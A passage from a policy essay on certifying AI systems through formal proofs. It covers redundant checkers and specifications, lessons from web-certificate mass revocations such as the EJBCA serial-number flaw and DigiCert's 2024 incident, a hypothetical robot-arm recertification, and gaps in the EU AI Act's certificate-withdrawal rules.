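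Using a different model as a reviewer seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. The model that wrote the pieces, reviewing them in a fresh session, did about as well as a strong model from another company, but the two found partly different errors. The best pair, one review by each model, found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model's ability may have mattered more than the fact that it was different. Song worked alone and had to exclude one set of records of doubtful origin, so these results need repeating.

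### Matching the second component to the flaw

Diversity protects a certificate only if it applies to the flawed component. A second checker will still confirm a proof about the wrong requirement, just as two programs with the Frozen Heart flaw accepted each other's proofs.

A second specification can help with that. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which researchers wrote two specifications independently and compared them with formal methods before anyone wrote a program. For the robot arm, one team might write v ≤ 0.25 and the other v² ≤ 0.0625. A prover checking whether these are equivalent would find a counterexample such as v = −2, which reveals the missing absolute value. The method fails if both teams forget that the arm can move backwards, or if the teams aren't really independent. In another experiment that Knight and Leveson describe, the same person wrote all the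 specifications, in three specification languages.

Flaws in a world model are harder to catch by comparing it with other models, because experts in a field often make the same mistake, as happened with the five nuclear piping programs. Measuring the real system is usually more useful.

| Extra protection | Flawed checker | Flawed specification | Flawed world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checker written from the same rules | Catches many programming errors, but may share misunderstandings | No help | No help |
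| Second checker with a different design | Usually better, though any translation between them also needs checking | No help | No help |
| Second specification from a separate team | No help | Catches mistakes that only one team made | No help |
| Second world model from a separate team | No help | No help | Catches some errors, but may have the same omissions |
| Measurements and trials of real systems | May expose an unsafe system by chance | Can reveal a missing requirement | Usually the best protection |
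| Random changes to each copy's memory layout | Makes some attacks harder, but leaves the logic unchanged | No help | No help |
| Staged release | Limits failures that are quick and visible | Limits failures that are quick and visible | Limits failures that are quick and visible |

A second checker is the cheapest of these measures. Once it is written, checking each proof takes only some computer time. A second specification takes experts months, and measurements need laboratories and real machines. An authority with a limited budget could easily end up with three checkers and one specification, even though in Paulson's experience bad models and axioms did far more damage than soundness bugs. AI systems that search for kernel bugs make extra checkers more worthwhile than they were when he wrote that in 2012, but the authority should probably pay for a second team to write the specification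 before a third checker.

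## Withdrawing and renewing certificates after a shared flaw

A flaw may get past every checker and specification an authority pays for, however many there are. The authority must then find out which certificates are no longer justified, decide whether the systems they cover may run in the meantime, and renew the certificates it can. The table compares other fields' rules for this. The last row covers web certificates, which identify websites to browsers and have the strictest deadlines.

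| Field | Who must report | What triggers action | May systems keep running? | Deadline | What restores approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooling models (10 CFR 50.46) | The plant's owner | An error in the model | Usually, if the plant still meets the limits | 30 days to report a large error | An analysis that shows compliance |
| Aircraft (airworthiness directives) | The manufacturer, and airlines for serious defects | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | Only as the directive allows | Set for each case, sometimes before the next flight | The ordered repair or an approved alternative |
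| Security chips (Common Criteria assurance continuity) | Nobody, but the holder may ask for a reassessment | The holder's request | Yes | None for a new attack | A successful reassessment or a new evaluation |
| Security chips (EU scheme) | The certificate's holder | An exploitable flaw or suspected non-compliance | Often, though suspension can restrict use | Varies by step | A corrected product or a new certificate |
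| EU harmonised standards | Nobody, but a member state or the European Parliament may object | A standard that falls short of the law | Yes, unless the product itself breaks the law | None for existing products | Evidence of compliance by another route |
| Web certificates | The issuer | A false or improperly issued certificate | In effect no, because browsers may refuse to connect | 24 hours or five days | A new certificate |

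The nuclear rule is the best precedent for handling a flawed checker or world model, because an error in the model is enough to trigger it, whereas an aviation authority must first find an unsafe condition in the aircraft. A flawed proof checker could undermine certificates for years without any system behaving dangerously, so a rule that requires an unsafe condition would take effect too late.

The shortest deadlines apply where certificates are usually easiest to replace. This is sensible, but rule-makers can overestimate how easily everyone can replace a certificate, as they did with website certificates.

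### A missing bit in the serial numbers

A web certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. The two groups write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. A browser maker can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules, which would make that issuer's certificates nearly worthless.

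Since 30 September 2016 the rules have required every serial number to contain at least 64 random bits. Several issuers used a program called EJBCA, which generated 64-bit serial numbers by default. Keyfactor's *EJBCA 6.15.2 Release Notes* explain that the developers had chosen this length long before the rule, "largely arbitrarily". But serial numbers must be positive, and in the format certificates use, a positive 64-bit number starts with a 0. EJBCA's serial numbers therefore had only 63 random bits, which halved the number of possible values.

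The flawed serial numbers all started with a 0 bit, but so do half of all correctly generated ones, so nobody could spot the error in a single certificate. The chance that twenty correctly generated numbers would all start with 0 is about one in a million. Hurst (2019) acknowledged in *Google Trust Services* that Google's auditors had looked at certificates one at a time. HARICA, a Greek issuer, used 96 random bits before switching to EJBCA in 2018. It then checked that the new numbers were 64 bits long but didn't examine how the program generated them, according to HARICA (2019).

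In February 2019, people on a public Mozilla forum noticed the pattern while discussing whether browsers should trust another company, DarkMatter. Google, which had issued 100,836 affected certificates, found that 7,171 were still valid. It revoked 86.5% of these within the five days the rules allowed.

Apple's *DigiCert* (2019), an incident report named after the company that vouched for Apple's issuing service, describes a much larger problem. It affected 877,253 web certificates, of which about 558,000 were still valid when Apple confirmed the flaw. Apple's checking program had raised alerts about the serial numbers, but in April 2017 staff decided that the alerts were wrong and suppressed them.

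Apple could have revoked all the certificates within five days, but it judged that interrupting its services would do more harm than the missing bit. It revoked the last certificate on 10 July, four months later. Schneier (2019), in *CAs Reissue Over One Million Weak Certificates*, agreed that the flaw wasn't really a security problem, since the random bits defend against attacks on old methods that browsers no longer accept. He still supported replacing the certificates because "the point of a standard is that it's to be followed".

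Apple was probably right about the danger, but it was judging its own mistake, and a reviewer had to press it for dates. An authority that lets certificate holders weigh these risks should at least make them commit to a timetable.

GoDaddy's count of affected certificates depended on how people read the rule. The company first announced more than 1.8 million, then 12,152 in use, and finally none (Reynolds 2019, *GoDaddy*, and later company replies). GoDaddy had discarded any random number whose first eight bits were all 0. A reviewer calculated that this left log₂(255 × 2⁵⁶), or about 63.994 bits. GoDaddy maintained that it had complied because it started with 64 random bits, and the reviewers closed the case because the rule was ambiguous. An authority with an ambiguous specification would likewise be unable to count its invalid certificates until people agreed on what the specification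 requires.

### DigiCert's 24 hours

Until 2018, an issuer had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if any of 15 reasons applied. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) allowed more time for the less urgent ones. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* keep the 24-hour limit for cases such as a stolen key or a faulty check of whether the customer controls the website's domain, and set a five-day limit for most other breaches of the rules. The issuer should consider the consequences of revocation when it picks a date, but it can't go past the limit.

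In July 2024 DigiCert, a large issuer, found a mistake in one of its checks of domain control. A customer proves control by adding a random value to the domain's records, and one version of the check requires an underscore before the value. DigiCert had sometimes left out the underscore. This counted as a faulty domain check, so the 24-hour limit for withdrawing certificates applied to 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

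According to DigiCert's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July, but some never received the email and others thought it was a phishing attempt. Most customers didn't use software that replaces certificates automatically, and even some that did couldn't replace them all in a day. Hospitals, telephone networks and cloud services were among the customers that risked losing service.

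One customer, the health-industry company Alegeus Technologies, asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which a US judge can grant quickly and sometimes without hearing the other side. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) says an applicant must show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win its case, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The court granted the order at about 19:00 UTC on 30 July, before the 24 hours were up, although Alegeus had agreed to terms that let DigiCert revoke its certificates.

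The order protected only Alegeus, but less than an hour later DigiCert postponed the deadline for everyone to 3 August, citing the threat to critical infrastructure. At first it planned to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to qualify that reviewing the claims overwhelmed its staff. DigiCert then gave the extra time to every customer that hadn't finished, and revoked the last web certificates on the evening of 3 August.

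DigiCert had good reason to worry about being punished for revoking certificates late. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another issuer, Entrust, partly because of late revocations. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions, but that this delay alone would not lead to a penalty. That was humane, but it left DigiCert to decide whether to break a rule that everybody expected it to follow.

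A commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked every affected certificate first and told customers afterwards. That would have prevented the court order and the delay, but it would also have cut off the hospitals.

A member of the Chrome team made a more promising suggestion, that an issuer could check control of a domain by three different methods when it issues the certificate. If one method later turned out to be faulty, the other two would still support the certificate, so nobody would have to revoke it. Requiring two checkers to accept every safety proof has the same advantage.

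### Mass revocation since 2025

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every issuer to have a plan for mass revocation, test it each year and improve it based on the results. Twenty-nine issuers voted for the rule and Entrust abstained. Since 1 December 2025, issuers have had to declare publicly that they have such a plan. They can keep the plan private but must show it to their auditors, according to *Mass Revocation Plans*.

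Plans for revoking certificates are hard to test realistically. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's proposals, one participant objected to revoking working certificates as a test, because customers' contracts didn't allow it. An authority for AI systems could avoid this dispute by making test suspensions a condition of every certificate.

In April 2026, EJBCA turned out to have another flaw. Issuers must check from their own network that an applicant controls a domain, then confirm the result from other places on the internet. EJBCA's automated service could skip the first check. The flaw affected SSL.com and HARICA, as the 2019 flaw had.

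Wayne's *EJBCA* (2026), a post on Mozilla's mailing list, reports that SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours. That is about 20 times as many as DigiCert revoked, in a fifth of the time. The comparison makes SSL.com's plan look better than it was, because all the affected certificates came through an automated service, so their owners already had software that could request new ones. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes the flaw as a breach of policy and reports no sign that anyone obtained a certificate wrongly. Keyfactor, which makes the EJBCA software, offered a temporary workaround and scheduled a corrected release for May.

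A plan doesn't always prevent delays. In October 2025 the Chinese issuer SHECA (2025) reported a delayed revocation even though it was following its plan and only 1,391 of the 6,920 affected certificates were still valid.

In summer 2026, HARICA had to revoke certificates within five days because they broke its own policy, although they were acceptable to Chrome. HARICA (2026) explains that it had copied a deadline from Chrome's policy into its own and forgotten to update it when Chrome allowed more time. A week later it announced a second revocation, covering server certificates issued between 27 March and 20 July. CESNET, which operates the Czech academic network, warned in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that customers had to replace even the certificates they had just renewed. HM, a university in Munich, set up a connection to another issuer at short notice, according to its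 *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026).

If issuers could choose which rules mattered, some would find every breach harmless. Still, revoking certificates over an outdated date in a document seems excessive, and an authority could reduce the burden by setting a longer deadline for errors that affect only the paperwork. HARICA's second revocation suggests that issuers should check replacement certificates for other faults before sending them out.

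The Forum is also making certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Under the 47-day limit, once an issuer corrects a fault in how it issues certificates, the last bad one will expire within 47 days even if nobody revokes it. Frequent renewal also forces customers to automate it. Certificates for AI systems could have short lifetimes too, but renewal would help only if the authority used the latest checker, specification and world model each time.

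### An invented example: 500 robot arms

Suppose an authority has certified 500 AI systems that control robot arms. All the certificates rely on the same proof checker, specification and world model, and the authority has kept every proof. If one of these three is flawed, the right response depends on which one it is.

The first case is a kernel bug in the checker that affects one unusual way of defining data. The authority searches the stored proofs for such definitions and finds them in 60. It immediately warns the operators who rely on those proofs and asks them to run their arms at reduced speed. It then runs the corrected checker on all 500 proofs, because a search can miss a definition that a proof builds indirectly.

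The corrected checker accepts 488 proofs and rejects 12, including two that the search had missed. The authority revokes those 12 certificates. Ten of the developers soon produce valid proofs of the same theorem and get their certificates back. The other two developers can't, because their arms can exceed the speed limit. The authority should also review everything else those two have submitted, in case they knew about the bug.

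Suppose the checker is sound, but the specification requires v ≤ 0.25 when it should require |v| ≤ 0.25. Rechecking the proofs doesn't help, because all 500 still pass. The authority has to approve a corrected specification, and then every developer has to prove that its arm meets it.

Some developers can reuse most of their old work. Suppose 200 of the arms have a mechanism that prevents them from moving backwards. Their developers only have to prove that v is never negative. Then |v| equals v, and the rest follows from the old theorem. This proof assumes the mechanism works, so an inspector should check the mechanism. The other 300 arms need new proofs about backward movement. If 240 developers find one without changing the arm, the other 60 still have to change their controllers or lose their certificates.

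If a world model is flawed, the authority should first measure real arms. Suppose it finds the gravity error described earlier, so that an arm stays within its limit only if its controller cuts the power at 0.20 metres per second or less.

The authority looks up the cut-off speed of every arm. On 350 arms it is 0.20 or lower, so they can keep running. The other 150 must lower it or stop. All 500 eventually need proofs in a corrected model, but the measurements give their owners time to produce them. If nobody can bound the error, the authority cannot sort the arms this way and may have to stop them all.

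### The records and computer time this needs

The authority can't withdraw and renew certificates properly unless it has recorded the exact version of the checker, specification and world model behind each one. For an SMT solver, it must also record the settings. A list of finished products isn't enough, as Estonia's experience with ROCA showed.

The authority should store each proof as plain data that a different checker can read. If it keeps only the source files, somebody must first rerun every tactic, which takes longer and may fail with a newer version of the software. The archive should also include the proofs that SMT solvers output, so nobody has to repeat their searches.

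It also needs a register of every deployed copy, with the operator's contact details and a digital fingerprint of the software. The fingerprint shows whether the copy is the same system that the theorem describes. The register should also record how quickly each operator can install a replacement, because DigiCert learned only during the emergency how many of its customers could not do so quickly.

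Re-running finished proofs is fast enough to be a routine response. Lean's official kernel checks Mathlib in about half an hour. If each of the 500 proofs were as large as Mathlib, the kernel would take about 281 hours to check them all on one machine, or less than six hours on 50 machines. Running nanoda as well would bring the total on 50 machines to a little over eight hours.

Some proofs take much more computation to check. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales et al., 2017) reports that checking its numerical inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, which is ten hours on 500 processors if the work divides evenly. Safety proofs that depend on heavy calculation could be more like this than like Mathlib. An authority should therefore time a complete re-run every year, much as web issuers now have to test their revocation plans.

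### Choices that can't wait for certainty

An authority has to decide whether to suspend certificates immediately or allow a grace period. The decision depends partly on how long it will take to identify the unsafe systems. Suppose two of the 500 arms are dangerous, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone on any given day. Letting all the arms run during six hours of rechecking gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury. If the authority needs 90 days to agree on a new specification and collect new proofs, the chance is about 1 in 6. A short grace period is easy to justify for a kernel bug, but a flawed specification usually calls for temporary limits on the arms until the new proofs are ready.

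If there is evidence that somebody is exploiting the flaw, however, the authority should suspend any certificate that could depend on it, as the web rules require when a key is stolen.

The authority also has to decide when to publish the flaw. With a kernel bug, it has an advantage that the Wi-Fi industry lacked in 2017, because it already holds all the proofs. It can stop accepting new proofs, privately run the corrected checker on the existing ones, and publish a day or two later with a list of the certificates that failed. A longer delay would be hard to defend, since a dishonest developer may already know about the bug.

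A flawed specification is different because the authority can't repair the systems itself. Hundreds of operators have to know about the flaw before they can protect anyone, and they are unlikely to keep it secret for long. The authority should tell them first, with instructions for safe temporary operation, and publish soon afterwards. The 2019 serial-number flaw is a good argument for openness. Google, GoDaddy and SSL.com learned from a public discussion that they might be affected, and Apple's investigation began with the release notes for EJBCA.

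Approving a corrected checker quickly is risky, since a hurried correction may contain another bug. Lean's kernel needed more soundness fixes within weeks of the Collatz one. But if the correction only adds a missing check, the authority can start rechecking existing certificates with the new version at once and wait for a thorough review before issuing new ones. The new version can't accept a proof that the old one would have rejected, so at worst the recheck misses a bad proof or wrongly rejects a good one.

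This argument fails if the fix also changes the checker in other ways. Developers should therefore release the smallest possible security fix separately from other improvements.

The hardest cases are systems that are dangerous to stop, such as one that controls a hospital's oxygen supply. DigiCert's experience suggests that an authority can't identify these systems fairly after the emergency begins, when hundreds of operators are asking for exceptions. It should identify them when it first certifies them and reviews their plans for handing over control. Each plan should also set how long the AI system may run without a valid certificate.

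Some operators will still go to court. If the law sets the deadline and the exceptions, a judge can apply a public rule instead of having to weigh one company's losses against an unfamiliar technical standard at short notice. The authority should also have evidence ready of how a delay could harm other people, because the operator asking for more time is unlikely to present it.

### What the EU AI Act covers

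The EU AI Act already has rules for withdrawing certificates from high-risk AI systems. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some of these systems and issue the certificates. National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies.

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body can therefore restrict a system without stopping it completely. The provider can appeal the decision.

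Under Article 36, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements for its role or neglects its duties. The body then has ten days to tell the providers it has certified. The authority must assess the effect on the body's certificates, report within three months, and have the body suspend or withdraw any that it "unduly issued". Other certificates can stay valid for nine months after the designation is withdrawn if the competent national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

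Article 36 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 44 will have little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. The EU postponed those requirements in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

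Neither article fits a flaw in a shared tool very well. Suppose five notified bodies have each certified 100 of the robot arms with the same faulty checker. Article 44 applies when a system fails the requirements, but the bug shows only that the evidence behind a certificate may be invalid. A notified body could argue that an arm without valid evidence of safety doesn't comply, since the Act also requires technical documentation. A provider could reply that the arm hasn't changed and may be safe. Both arguments are reasonable, and settling the dispute could take longer than rechecking all 500 proofs.

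Article 36 is an even worse fit, because a notified body that used an approved checker in good faith probably hasn't neglected its duties. The article's rule on unduly issued certificates would be useful, but it applies only after an authority has acted against the body. If an authority did withdraw a designation, the body that took over could use the same faulty checker, since the article doesn't require a different one. Five national authorities could also reach different decisions about the same bug.

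Other parts of EU law help in some cases. If the flawed specification is in a harmonised standard, a member state can formally object to it. National market surveillance authorities can order risky AI systems to be corrected or recalled, but the evidence they need about those systems may not exist when a checker's flaw is first discovered. Providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, so there may be no certificate from a notified body to suspend.

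The EU could close much of this gap with a fairly small change to the Act. The Act could make the loss of supporting evidence a separate ground for temporarily suspending or restricting a certificate, and require anyone who finds a flaw in a shared checker, specification or world model to report it to one EU office. That office could order every notified body to recheck the affected certificates by the same date.
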